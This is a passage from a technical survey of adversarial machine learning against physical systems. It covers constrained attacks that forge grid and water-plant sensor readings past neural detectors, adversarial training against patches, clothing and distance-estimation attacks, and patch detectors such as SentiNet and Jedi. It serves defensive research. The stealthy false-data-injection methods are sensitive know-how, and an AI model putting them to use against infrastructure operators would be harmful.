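The high figure at 1 to 3 metres and over 45° does not fit the pattern. The table pools seven different objects, so the figure may partly reflect which of them appeared in those photographs. A common way to test attacks is to paste a transformed patch onto the picture. This method predicted 59.85% success in the close oblique views where the real patch almost never worked.

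In computer reconstructions of 59 other scenes, patches made without expectation over transformation almost never worked away from the original view. Accounting for changes of viewpoint and scale when optimising the patches helped most, and accounting only for blur or camera noise hardly helped. The non-printability score made little difference. Penalising large pixel changes didn't weaken the patches much, so geometry constrained these attacks much more than contrast did.

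### Moving three meters without breaking the law

For meters, the attacker can follow the loss gradient after removing the part that breaks the physical law. With one law whose coefficients are a, the projection of the gradient g is

g − (a·g / a·a) · a

In the ammeter example, a is (1, −1, −1). Suppose the gradient is (3, 1, −1), so raising Meter 1 or 2, or lowering Meter 3, would increase the detector's loss. a·g is 3 − 1 + 1 = 3 and a·a is also 3, so the attacker subtracts a once from the gradient and gets (2, 2, 0). This is a valid direction because 2 = 2 + 0. Adding half of it to true readings of 10, 6 and 4 amperes gives 11, 7 and 4, which still satisfy the constraint because 11 = 7 + 4.

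The physical law makes this attack only slightly less effective. The loss initially rises by 3.32 per unit of distance along the original gradient and by 2.83 along the projected one. The projected perturbation does not alter Meter 3's reading, so the attacker needs to control only two of the meters.

### ConAML's attacker

Li and colleagues designed ConAML for an attacker who has access to neither the operator's model nor its training data. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar historical data and counts on inputs that fool it to fool the operator's model too. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the linear laws relating the compromised meters' readings, or can estimate them by watching those readings.

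The attack has to work whatever the unseen meters show. ConAML samples possible values for them from the historical data and combines each set with the real readings of the compromised meters. It then searches for a single change that makes the substitute model misclassify enough of these combinations.

Each step of the search computes the gradient and sets the entries for unseen meters to zero. It then divides the compromised meters into independent ones, whose values the attacker can choose freely, and dependent ones, whose values follow from physical laws. ConAML keeps the gradient for the independent meters and calculates the changes to the dependent ones. It scales the result so that the largest change has a fixed size, and repeats the step until the model makes an error or the search reaches its limit.

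ConAML's rule differs from the projection described above. With Meters 2 and 3 as the independent meters, it turns the gradient (3, 1, −1) into the change (0, 1, −1), which raises the loss half as fast as (2, 2, 0) for the same distance. The rule can even lower the loss. If the gradient is (−3, 1, 1), the rule gives the change (2, 1, 1), and the loss initially changes at a rate proportional to −6 + 1 + 1 = −4. Li and colleagues rejected projected gradient descent because neural networks are not convex, but the projection depends only on the attack set, which is convex here. Attackers could therefore probably do better than the ConAML results suggest.

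For inequalities, the search follows the gradient until a step would break a limit. It then treats that limit as an equation for one step, which moves the readings parallel to the boundary, before trying the unconstrained gradient again.

The ConAML attack was tested on a standard simulated power grid with 39 connection points and 46 lines. The attacker starts with false readings that already pass the operator's consistency check, but a neural network has learned to recognise such readings from the current in each line. ConAML then alters the readings further while obeying the same physical laws. Before this change, the network's overall accuracy was 98.3%.

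The other test used data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working treatment plant built for research. Readings from seven flow meters had to satisfy three rules: one meter's reading could not exceed another's, two readings had to agree within 0.0403, and the sums of two pairs had to agree within 0.153. The detector was 97.2% accurate before the attack.

For comparison, Li and colleagues tested a 2019 method by Erba and colleagues in which the attacker sees every meter. The method passes false readings through an autoencoder trained on normal data, which should make them follow normal physical patterns. The table gives the share of these readings that the neural network still detected.

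| Attacker | Grid: 10 meters | Grid: 13 | Grid: 15 | Water: 2 meters | Water: 5 | Water: 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the model and all readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Knows all readings but not the model | 21.1% | 48.9% | 30.0% | 0% | 53.2% | 89.3% |
| Knows the model but only its own readings | 0% | 5.4% | 8.1% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Black-box, only its own readings | 14.4% | 4.3% | 28.1% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 1.14% |
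| Autoencoder method | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.3% | 86.1% | 88.4% |

The black-box attack hid between 72% and 96% of the false grid readings and more than 97% of the false water readings. The autoencoder method fooled the grid's neural network every time, but more than 90% of its examples violated the physical laws, so the operator's ordinary check would have removed those.

Attackers without access to the model were less successful in most cases when they could see all the meters. With seven water meters, the detector caught 89.3% of the readings from the attacker who saw every meter, but only 1.14% of those from the attacker who saw fewer. A likely explanation is that the better-informed attacker stopped as soon as a change fooled the substitute model, perhaps by a narrow margin. The less-informed attacker had to fool the substitute under many possible values of the unseen meters, which probably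 produced changes that transferred better. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so the 89.3% does not measure what the physical laws prevent.

In image tests, a smaller change usually counts as a better attack, but Li and colleagues wanted the grid attacker's total error to be large, because a very small error would not mislead the operator. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) likewise states that the adversarial change must hide the original attack without cancelling its physical effect. In the grid test, the black-box attacks injected errors with an L2 norm of 1,843 to 9,079, compared with 1,050 to 1,579 for the autoencoder method.

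The water test is weaker evidence of real harm. The false readings there were normal readings plus random noise, and the injected errors had a 2-norm of only 0.31 to 0.41. A change that hides noise from the detector might not hide an attempt to overflow a tank.

The time limit hardly restricted either attack. The black-box search took 132 to 210 milliseconds on the grid and at most 452 milliseconds on the water data, while traditional grid control systems sample their meters every 2 to 4 seconds. But if the meters had reported ten times a second, all the black-box grid attacks would have been too slow on the researchers' computer.

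### One change prepared in advance

An attacker can avoid the time limit by computing a single change in advance and adding it to whatever the meters read. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, search for such a universal perturbation by solving

min_δ ½‖δ‖² subject to g(xᵢ + δ) ≤ b and y·f(xᵢ + δ) < 0 for every i

The sample inputs xᵢ all have the same correct label y, which is 1 or −1. The classifier is wrong when y·f is negative. The function g can be non-linear as long as it has a gradient, so the method covers ratios between readings as well as sums.

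The CAPX algorithm turns each condition into a penalty. It adjusts the change to lower the total and increases the penalties for conditions that the change still breaks. CAPX uses all the samples together, while ConAML goes through them one at a time, and different samples can pull the change in opposite directions.

A second version, CAPx, computes a separate change for each input. The table gives success rates with a 2-norm limit of 0.4. An attack counts as successful only if it fools the classifier and satisfies the constraints.

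| Data | CAPX, shared change | ConAML, shared change | CAPx, separate changes | Plain PGD, separate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 2.9% | 0.0% | 45.2% | 0.0% |
| Network traffic | 58.3% | 10.3% | 83.8% | 2.2% |
| Medical-device traffic | 75.4% | 35.1% | 97.8% | 12.6% |
| SWaT water treatment | 49.6% | 10.7% | 91.2% | 32.8% |
| WADI water distribution | 12.2% | 1.1% | 25.6% | 1.0% |

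On SWaT, CAPX found its shared change in 2.6 seconds, while ConAML took 458 seconds. A standard universal attack that ignored the constraints never succeeded on four of the five datasets. Plain PGD also had low success rates on the same data, which suggests that the constraints stopped many attacks designed for images. But CAPX shows that most of this protection disappears when the attacker takes the constraints into account.

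The ConAML figures here do not contradict the much higher success rates that Li and colleagues reported. Their attack tailors its change to the current readings of the compromised meters, while Nishad and colleagues used one change for all inputs. Li and colleagues also aimed to hide false readings, whereas Nishad and colleagues computed the shared change from normal inputs, so on the water data it triggers false alarms.

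For SWaT and WADI, the constraint came from the data. It is a weighted sum of the readings, with weights chosen so that the sum is near zero for normal readings. For forged readings, the sum may exceed its normal average by at most one standard deviation. This only loosely represents the plant's physics. The constraint combines all the relations found in the data into one sum and sets only an upper limit, so a forgery could break several relations whose errors cancel. An operator who checked each relation separately would probably stop some of these attacks.

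### When a larger attack set covers a smaller one

A defender does not always need to know the physical laws. If every change in a physical attack set P also belongs to the larger set S, then

max_δ∈P J(θ, x + δ, y) ≤ max_δ∈S J(θ, x + δ, y)

Removing options from an attacker cannot raise the highest possible loss. A model that is correct throughout S is therefore also correct throughout its subset P, even if most of S could never occur physically. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) uses this argument when it tests a grid detector against attackers who edit its input values directly. These edits are not feasible grid manipulations, but the paper treats the results as bounds on the damage from any attack within the same budget.

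The argument holds only if the test finds the worst change in S. The attacks in that paper include random search and PGD on a substitute model, and either could miss a damaging change that is physically feasible.

A more common problem is that P does not lie inside S. Physical laws restrict the direction of a change but usually not its size. Training against independent errors of up to 1 ampere covers the forgery (11, 7, 4) when the true readings are (10, 6, 4), but not (20, 11, 9), which obeys the same law. Training against pixel changes of up to 8/255 covers very faint stickers but not the 7 by 7 patch. The training may still help against these larger changes, but the containment argument gives no reason to expect it to.

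Enlarging S until it contains every forgery that obeys the physical laws can make the model useless. If S let each reading change independently by up to 10 amperes, it would include (20, 11, 9), but also many of the normal states of a junction like this one. A classifier that had to give the same answer in all of them could hardly tell one state from another. Training only on changes that obey the laws avoids this problem, but the defender must then describe those laws correctly.

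### When the constraints help the defender

Physical laws give complete protection when they leave the attacker nothing to change. If the attacker controls r meters and the laws impose n independent conditions on changes to their readings, the attacker can change those readings in r − n independent directions. In the ammeter example, an attacker who controls only Meter 1 has no free direction, because the uncompromised Meters 2 and 3 determine its reading. An attacker who controls Meters 1 and 2 has one, and an attacker who controls all three has two.

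An attacker who controls only Meter 1 cannot forge its reading without breaking the law, even though its true reading varies whenever the other two do. Li and colleagues argue that in practice a valid change always exists, because if the laws fixed the compromised readings completely, those readings would never vary and there would be no reason to install the meters. This reasoning holds only if the laws involve the compromised meters alone.

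Forged readings that pass the power grid's consistency check are guaranteed to exist once the number of compromised meters exceeds the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns the operator estimates from them. The simulated grid has 46 measurements and about 39 unknowns, so the threshold is seven or eight meters. The tests used 10, 13 and 15 compromised meters, all above the threshold, so they do not show how much protection physical laws give when fewer meters are compromised. Li and colleagues propose future work on finding sensor placements that would tighten the attacker's constraints.

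Physical laws protect the system only if the operator checks readings against them. In the grid test, the neural network accepted every reading from the autoencoder method, but the ordinary consistency check would have stopped most of them. Keeping the laws secret is less dependable than checking them. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) describes an attacker who learns approximate relations between power and voltage from some of the sensors' past readings, without knowing the grid's layout or the operator's detectors.

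## Adversarial training against patches, stickers and other physical objects

Adversarial training usually prepares a network for faint changes across a whole picture, but a sticker strongly changes one small part of it. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, found that the usual training gives limited protection against two well-known physical attacks, and that training on adversarial rectangles gives much more. Later researchers have adapted this idea to moving patches, clothing and depth estimation, but they have mostly tested it on edited images instead of photographs of printed objects.

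### Eyeglass frames and stop signs

One of the two attacks uses eyeglass frames, covering 6.5% of the picture, with a printed pattern that makes a face-recognition network misidentify the wearer. Wu and colleagues tested it on a network that distinguishes ten people with 98.94% accuracy on unaltered pictures. The other attack, from Eykholt and colleagues, puts stickers on stop signs. Wu and colleagues tested it on 40 pictures of stop signs, using a network that classifies 16 types of road sign. In both tests the attacker had complete knowledge of the network, and any wrong label counted as a success.

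The researchers trained networks with PGD at infinity-norm limits of 4 and 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Training at 16 made no progress, so they also tried raising the limit gradually from 4 to 32. Against strong eyeglass attacks, even the most robust network was less than 40% accurate, and its accuracy on clean images had fallen below 70%. Raising the limit gradually preserved more clean accuracy but gave much less robustness. On the stop signs, the best PGD-trained network was 42.5% accurate after 1,000 attack steps, compared with 25% for the undefended network.

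They also tested randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each one and returns the most frequent label. Its accuracy was 62.5% on the stop signs, but below 20% against even fairly weak eyeglass attacks and often close to zero against strong ones.

### The wrong attack set or too hard a task

These failures have two possible explanations. Resisting norm-bounded attacks might have been too hard for the networks to learn, or they might have learned it well but gained little protection against stickers and glasses.

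Wu and colleagues also attacked the defended networks with norm-bounded changes. At a limit of 8, the face network trained with limits rising to 16 kept 73.6% accuracy, while the undefended one had 0%. The corresponding road-sign networks had accuracies of 86.8% and 24.7%. A smoothed face network kept 83.0% accuracy under a 2-norm attack that left the undefended one with 3.2%. The networks had learned to resist the kind of changes they were trained on, which supports the explanation that they were trained on the wrong set of attacks.

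Difficulty still matters. The road-sign network trained with limits rising to 32 misclassified more than 90% of unaltered stop signs, so raising the limit far enough to cover stickers would not have worked here either.

### Training on the worst rectangle

Wu and colleagues chose the set of all rectangles of a fixed size, placed anywhere in the picture. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle across the picture, a few pixels at a time, and compute the loss at each position.
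2. Choose the position with the highest loss.
3. Run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle, allowing each value to move by up to half the scale.
4. Train the network on the altered picture with its original label.

This is adversarial training in the strict sense. Step 1 is slow because the grey rectangle has hundreds of possible positions in a face picture. A faster version computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture once, then adds up the squared gradient values inside each possible rectangle. For example, rectangles with gradient values (3, 0, 1) and (2, 2, 2) would have totals of 10 and 12, so the second would rank higher. It then tries the grey rectangle only at the 30 highest-ranked positions for faces, or the 10 highest for signs.

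Accuracy under the stop-sign attack rose to 90.5% with the full search and 84% with the faster search. The 90.5% is the best result from 16 combinations of rectangle shape, search method and number of PGD steps. The worst combination reached 71%, which was still better than randomised smoothing. With only 40 signs, each counts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between the combinations mean little.

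Rectangle training also gave much better protection against the eyeglass frames, although they are not rectangular. Rectangles of 100 by 50 pixels and 70 by 70 pixels worked about equally well, as long as PGD ran for enough steps. The networks also resisted patterns confined to a large triangle, a heart and a group of smaller shapes.

Size mattered more than shape. The rectangles used in training covered about 10% of the picture. The next table shows the face networks' accuracy under an adversarial patch designed to produce one particular wrong label.

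| Share of picture covered | Undefended | PGD training, limit raised to 16 | Randomised smoothing | Rectangle training (100 by 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.7% | 48.3% | 62.0% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 36.3% | 97.8% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 23.5% | 24.7% | 81.2% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 19.0% | 16.0% | 24.2% |

Rectangle training still protected the network well against patches twice the trained size, but most of the protection disappeared at 25%. PGD training made the network more vulnerable to the smallest patches. Similarly, training the small linear model against independent changes made it more sensitive to joint shifts.

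Training against rectangles gave poor protection against norm-bounded attacks. With an attack limit of 4, rectangle-trained face networks had 0.4% to 3.4% accuracy, compared with 1.7% for the undefended network. Road-sign networks benefited more, with accuracy rising from 24.7% to between 39% and 47% at a limit of 8. Wu and colleagues call their method largely unhelpful against such attacks, which describes the face results better than the sign results.

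### Moving patches and shared patches

Searching with a grey rectangle may not find the worst place for an adversarial pattern, so Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, optimize the patch's location along with its pattern. After each gradient step, the attack tries shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and keeps the shift that raises the loss most. A version that needs less computation tries only one random direction.

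The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and on 43 types of German road signs, with 8 by 8 pixel patches that cover 6.25% of the picture. Half of each training batch was clean pictures. The table gives each network's robust accuracy against patches that move in the best direction.

| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10 | German road signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Random pattern, random place | 0.1% | 20.1% |
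| Adversarial pattern, fixed place | 14.9% | 6.1% |
| Adversarial pattern, random place | 36.7% | 83.6% |
| Adversarial pattern, moved in a random direction | 37.2% | 89.6% |
| Adversarial pattern, moved in the best direction | 54.9% | 89.4% |

On the road signs, training with adversarial patches in a fixed place gave less protection than training with meaningless patches in random places. The defender therefore has to vary the patches' position as well as their pattern.

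Searching for the best direction also uses about five times as many forward passes. When Rao and colleagues allowed every method 50 passes per attack, random placement with more gradient steps reached 64.3% on CIFAR-10, while the best-direction search reached 43.5%. On the road signs, the less compute-intensive search was still the best. So some of the apparent benefit of moving the patch on CIFAR-10 came from the extra computation.

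These figures also depend on how many steps the attack runs. A CIFAR-10 network trained against 25-step attacks with randomly placed patches had 81.9% accuracy after 100 attack steps but 42.8% after 1,000.

Rao and colleagues made a new patch for every picture, but an attacker who prints a patch has to use the same one in many scenes. Recomputing such a universal patch at every training step would take far too long, so Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, kept a collection of 1,000 patches and updated it throughout training. For each picture, their method tries five patches from the collection, chooses the most damaging, improves it with five gradient steps and trains the network on the result. It then moves the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved one, so a pixel of 0.4 that the attack changed to 0.8 becomes 0.5.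 Each stored patch is optimized to make the network predict its own assigned wrong label, which keeps the collection varied.

They tested this on small photographs, with patches covering about 14% of each. Under the worst of four attacks, accuracy was 2% for an undefended network, 6% after standard adversarial training and 53% with the new method. An earlier method, which updated a single patch during training, had 41% accuracy against attacks that started from random noise but only 9% against attacks that started from a piece of a real photograph. Testing it only with attacks that started from noise would have greatly overstated its robustness.

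Metzen and colleagues also trained a traffic-light detector against patches placed elsewhere in the scene. They measured mean average precision, which falls when the detector misses lights or reports lights that aren't there. A patch covering 0.45% of the picture reduced the undefended detector's score from 41% to 9%, while a detector trained with the best version of their method still scored 38%.

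### Clothing

A patterned shirt or a full outfit covers much more of its target than the patches above. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on ordinary photographs of many kinds of object, then tested whether they could find people under three attacks. One attack used a square patch, another used clothing with a repeating pattern, and the third used clothing with a pattern that resembled camouflage. For the clothing tests, the researchers rendered a three-dimensional figure in the adversarial outfit and placed it in photographs of different scenes.

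The table gives the average precision of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. A detector that found every person and reported nothing else would score 100%.

| Training | Patch | Repeating pattern | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Norm-bounded changes only | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Patches and norm-bounded changes | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
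| Full PBCAT method | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Training on patches alone did not help, even against a patch, and training on faint changes over the whole picture gave better protection against all three attacks. Wu and colleagues found almost the reverse. The studies used different tasks, and their training patches differed in strength. The patches could change a pixel value by up to 64 in PBCAT and by about twice as much in the rectangle training. Either difference might explain part of the result.

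Training with larger patches to imitate clothing did not work either. In one series of tests, doubling the width of the training patch lowered the score against the repeating pattern from 50.8% to 24.6%. The researchers suggest that a large, unrestricted patch obscures too much of the object for the network to learn from the picture.

PBCAT instead combines strong changes in small areas with faint ones everywhere. It places a patch at random on an object, divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the 32 where the loss gradient is largest. It then adds a change of up to 4/255 across the whole picture. Choosing the squares by gradient made a large difference. Against the repeating pattern, training with randomly chosen squares scored only 14.2%, while the full method scored 60.2% in the main comparison and 63.3% in the test of its components.

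The gains were uneven across detectors. DN-DETR, which has a different design, scored 56.8% against camouflage but only 16.8% against the repeating pattern. A third detector, FCOS, showed the reverse, scoring 26.0% against camouflage and 55.1% against the repeating pattern. Training on patches and faint noise can therefore help against clothing the detector has never seen, but a good result on one outfit doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

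The only test with real clothes used four videos from the designers of the two patterns. The PBCAT detector found the wearer in most frames, while the undefended one often failed. This test was easier than the simulated ones, in which the attacker knew the defended detector, because the clothes were made before the PBCAT detector and so were not optimised against it. Real clothing can still be a serious test of a defence, since *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one set of clothes defeated several.

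### Distance estimates

Some driving systems use a neural network to estimate the distance to each point in a single camera image. A pattern on the back of a car can make such a network overestimate the distance to the car. In *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023) trained two of these networks to resist such patterns.

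The training images were street scenes with pictures of objects such as cars pasted in at random distances and angles. The training attack could change up to a tenth of the object's pixels by any amount, which is a 0-norm limit. The networks learned to estimate distances without any measured distances to learn from. Training uses their estimates to reconstruct one view of the street from another, taken by a nearby camera or a moment later. Wrong estimates distort the reconstruction, and training reduces the distortion.

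For comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained the same networks with PGD, allowing changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average shift each attack caused in one network's distance estimates.

| Attack on the object's picture | Undefended | Trained on few, strong changes | Trained with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the pixels, any amount | 6.08 m | 0.25 m | 0.82 m |
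| A third of the pixels, any amount | 9.99 m | 0.52 m | 4.32 m |
| All pixels, by up to 0.1 | 11.68 m | 1.53 m | 1.38 m |
| Patch covering a tenth of the object | 2.71 m | 0.39 m | 0.40 m |

Training on few, strong changes was much better against attacks that could choose individual pixels. Against the patch, which is the easiest of these attacks to print, the two kinds of training were equally good. The second network's error against the patch was also the same after either kind of training, at 0.46 m. In this case, norm-bounded training also protected against patches. The mismatch between training and attack may have mattered less than in the face and road-sign tests because the training limit was fairly large, about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the attack changed only the object.

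Cheng and colleagues also attached a printed patch to the back of a real car and filmed it in traffic. The undefended network's distance map had a hole where the patch was, but the adversarially trained network's map did not. They show this in pictures and a video but give no error rates. A follow-up, *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024), extends the method to any network that estimates distances from a single image.

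Cheng and colleagues mention that lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can be attacked by sending false signals to the sensor or by using specially shaped objects. Their training alters only the pixels of a camera image, so it does not prepare a lidar system for either attack.

### Weather, blur and changes of angle

An attacker might also choose the viewing angle or wait for fog. Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, in *Beyond Lp Norms*, studied 24 such changes in simulation, including rotation, blur, noise, brightness, snow and clouds. Gradients were a poor guide to the most damaging setting because the loss rises and falls many times as, for example, the amount of cloud increases. Their attack therefore tries 50 random settings and keeps the most damaging one.

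On ImageNet, these attacks reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 68.4% to an average of 21.4%. A network trained on all 24 changes averaged 50.0%. Each training picture received one random change instead of the worst available, so the training was not adversarial. On a smaller set of ten classes, training with the worst of ten random changes gave similar robustness but took six times as much computation.

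Random changes are enough here, probably because most of these transformations have only a few adjustable settings. A rotation has one, its angle, so random draws soon cover the whole range. An 8 by 8 colour patch has 192 values, and random patterns almost never come close to the most damaging one. This fits the 0.1% accuracy that Rao and colleagues measured after training with random patches.

The gain from 21.4% to 50.0% probably overstates the benefit over normal practice, because the undefended network was trained without any altered pictures, while developers often include flipped, cropped or recoloured ones. Fifty random settings may also miss the worst case for transformations with many adjustable values, such as noise.

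Robustness carried over mainly between similar image changes. On ImageNet, training on one change raised accuracy against others in the same group, such as fog and snow, by 6 to 20 percentage points on average. Across groups, it lowered accuracy slightly on average. Training on geometric changes, noise, blur or weather lowered accuracy under altered brightness and contrast by 2 to 6 points, so training a network for different angles does not necessarily prepare it for different lighting.

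None of this training protected against faint adversarial noise. On the ten-class set, accuracy was 0% against noise with an infinity-norm limit of 2/255. When Sehwag and colleagues added norm-bounded examples to the training, this accuracy rose to 64%, and robustness to the physical changes fell by only 1 to 5 points.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Training against patches and physical changes has usually reduced clean accuracy much less than training against norm-bounded attacks has. The PBCAT row gives average precision, and the other rows give accuracy.

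| Training | Test images | Ordinary network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles, full search | Faces | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| Rectangles, full search | US road signs | 98.7% | 92.5% |
| Moving patches | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| Moving patches | German road signs | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Collection of shared patches | Small photographs | 55% | 59% |
| PBCAT | Photographs of people | 96.2% | 95.4% |
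| Weather, blur and other changes | ImageNet | 68.4% | 71.8% |

Rao and colleagues suggest that training on pictures with patches does not disturb how the network classifies clean pictures, because the two kinds of picture are so different. The patches may even keep the network from relying too much on any one part of an image.

The US road signs are the exception. The network that reached 90.5% under the stop-sign attack had a clean accuracy of only 92.5%. The faster search kept clean accuracy at 95.8% but gave less protection. One likely reason for the loss is that a 7 by 7 rectangle on a 32 by 32 picture can hide the part that distinguishes two signs, such as a digit on a speed limit. Rao and colleagues kept their patches out of the central 10 by 10 pixels because clean accuracy dropped significantly when random patches could cover them. Their good clean accuracy was therefore obtained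 without patches in the centre of the picture, where an attacker could still place a sticker.

### From edited images to real objects

Wu and colleagues pasted their stickers and glasses onto digital images, leaving out printing errors and changes of viewpoint. They regard the resulting accuracy as a lower bound, since a real attacker faces more difficulties. Li, Zhu and colleagues also argue that digital tests are sufficient, because physical attacks succeed less often once printed and photographed.

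This containment argument fails if the simulation leaves out a condition that affects the real picture. For example, a steep angle or poor light makes a sign harder to recognise even without a sticker, and a network may fail on a combination of sticker and viewing conditions that neither its training nor the digital test included.

Good results on digitally edited images do not always carry over to printed patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested several defences, mostly ones that find and remove patches, on 540 frames of printed patches filmed with a phone. Defences that worked well on edited images generally worked on the filmed frames too, but one of them fell behind many others because it often mistook people for patches. Brighter light weakened the attack, and the defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight ahead. An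 adversarially trained network removes nothing from the image, so it would not fail in quite the same way, but its performance on real objects still needs to be measured.

Digital tests remain common. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (October 2026) penalises unprintable colours when training patches against person detectors and vision-language models, but applies all the patches digitally. The paper explains that "physical" describes its threat model, not its tests.

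There is also little evidence on networks that control a vehicle. *Off the Rails* (2026) used simulated patches to attack several driving planners, which turn camera images into a planned path. On one recorded drive, the most resilient planner's performance dropped by 10.2%. Its developers had trained it on altered copies of its input images, though not on adversarial patches, and it remained highly vulnerable to digital attacks. Over a larger set of drives, another planner's performance dropped by at most 3.3%. The paper attributes this small drop to the limits of a single patch that has to work everywhere, since digital attacks greatly reduced that planner's performance too.

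A recorded drive also cannot show how one mistake leads to another. In closed-loop tests, the planner's decisions change what its camera sees next, and *AD²* (2026) reports that researchers have done very little work on adversarial robustness under these conditions.

Patches can also make robots fail. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, designed a patch that makes robots repeat wrong movements until they fail at their task, and also proposed a defence. The attack needs no knowledge of the robot arm or the design of the model that controls it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, computed a fixed patch from only the first part of a robot's movement. The patch significantly reduced the share of tasks completed in simulation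 and on real robots.

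## Detecting patches and other physical attacks on cameras

A physical attack must be visible to the camera, so a detector can search the image for it. Patch detectors often catch more than 90% of the patches that researchers paste into digital pictures. There is much less evidence from photographs of real objects, and attackers who knew how the detectors worked have defeated some of them.

### Why a general detector may miss a patch

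General image detectors mostly look for signs of faint noise. Feature squeezing, for example, smooths the picture and raises an alarm if the classifier's output changes. But attackers usually optimise a printed patch to work at many distances and angles, so it may still fool the classifier after mild smoothing, leaving the output almost unchanged.

*That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, describes a similar gap in AdvIT, a detector that checks whether the apparent motion between video frames is consistent. AdvIT can detect noise computed separately for each frame because that noise does not move with the scene, but it can miss a sticker, which moves with the object it is stuck to.

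Direct tests of general detectors on photographed patches are scarce. The nearest substitute is a test in *Segment and Complete* (2021), in which Liu, Levine and colleagues pasted 100-by-100-pixel patches into everyday photographs from the COCO collection, then cleaned up the pictures with JPEG compression or the smoothing used in feature squeezing. The table gives the mean average precision of an object detector, a network that finds and labels objects in a picture.

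| Defence | No attack | Uninformed attack | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Adversarial training | 40.2% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| JPEG compression | 45.6% | 37.2% | 18.0% |
| Smoothing | 46.0% | 38.1% | 17.5% |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0% | 45.0% | 44.0% |

Smoothing restored much of the lost precision when the attacker did not expect it, but very little when the attacker did. The patches were never printed or photographed, so smoothing might do worse against printed ones. The test also measured how well the object detector recovered, not how often an alarm would have sounded.

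### Finding the region that controls the answer

A patch designed for any scene must outweigh everything else in the picture. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, turned this into a test. If a region of the picture is an adversarial patch, pasting it into other pictures should change their labels too. SentiNet works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap of the areas that contributed most to the classifier's answer, and keep those above 15% of the maximum.
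2. Classify segments of the picture to find other plausible labels, such as that of the real object. Subtract the heatmaps for those labels, so that mainly the suspicious region remains.
3. Paste the region into 100 clean pictures and count how many now get the suspicious label.
4. Paste random noise of the same shape into the same pictures and record how confident the classifier remains.
5. Raise an alarm if the count and the confidence are together unusually high compared with the results for clean pictures.

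Step 4 is included because a large, harmless object also changes labels by covering what is behind it. When this happens, noise of the same shape also disturbs the classifier.

The researchers tested SentiNet with the "toaster" patch of Brown and colleagues, which covered about a quarter of each picture. SentiNet detected 333 of the 338 successful attacks (98.5%) and falsely flagged 4.8% of clean pictures. It did worse when they printed the patch and filmed it beside a banana, detecting the patch in 93.7% of the frames that contained it and falsely flagging 9.8% of the frames without it.

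Chou and colleagues also tried to hide the patch from the heatmap. An attacker who could change the whole picture could imitate any heatmap, but changes inside the patch affected only the heatmap nearby. An attacker limited to the patch could shrink the heatmap around it, but the patch then fooled the classifier less often. These results are encouraging, but Chou and colleagues were testing their own detector, and outside researchers have broken several other detectors that passed their designers' tests.

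SentiNet also relies on the patch working in many scenes. A patch made for one scene may not change the labels of other pictures, so it could pass step 3. SentiNet was also slow, taking about 2.5 seconds per picture, mostly to divide the picture into segments.

*Jujutsu* (2021) also starts from the most influential region. In a test with patches covering 7% of the picture, it detected over 97% of adversarial examples, with a false alarm rate of 0.67%. Locating a patch exactly is harder than noticing it. In *Jedi*, Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023) counted a patch as located if it and the detector's mask overlapped on more than half of the area they covered together. By this standard, Jujutsu located only 11% of patches in one test and 19% in another.

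### Looking for unusual detail

Jedi itself looks for areas with too much detail, measured by Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness i. An area with a single shade of grey has an entropy of 0 bits, one with four equally common shades has 2 bits, and one with all 256 shades equally common has 8 bits.

The attacker has to pack a lot of information into a small area, so patches tend to have high entropy. Tarchoun and colleagues tracked the entropy of one patch as an attack created it from a plain surface. The entropy soon passed the average for natural pictures and came close to that of random noise. Across a collection of patches, average entropy was about 30% higher than in natural pictures, though the two ranges overlapped slightly.

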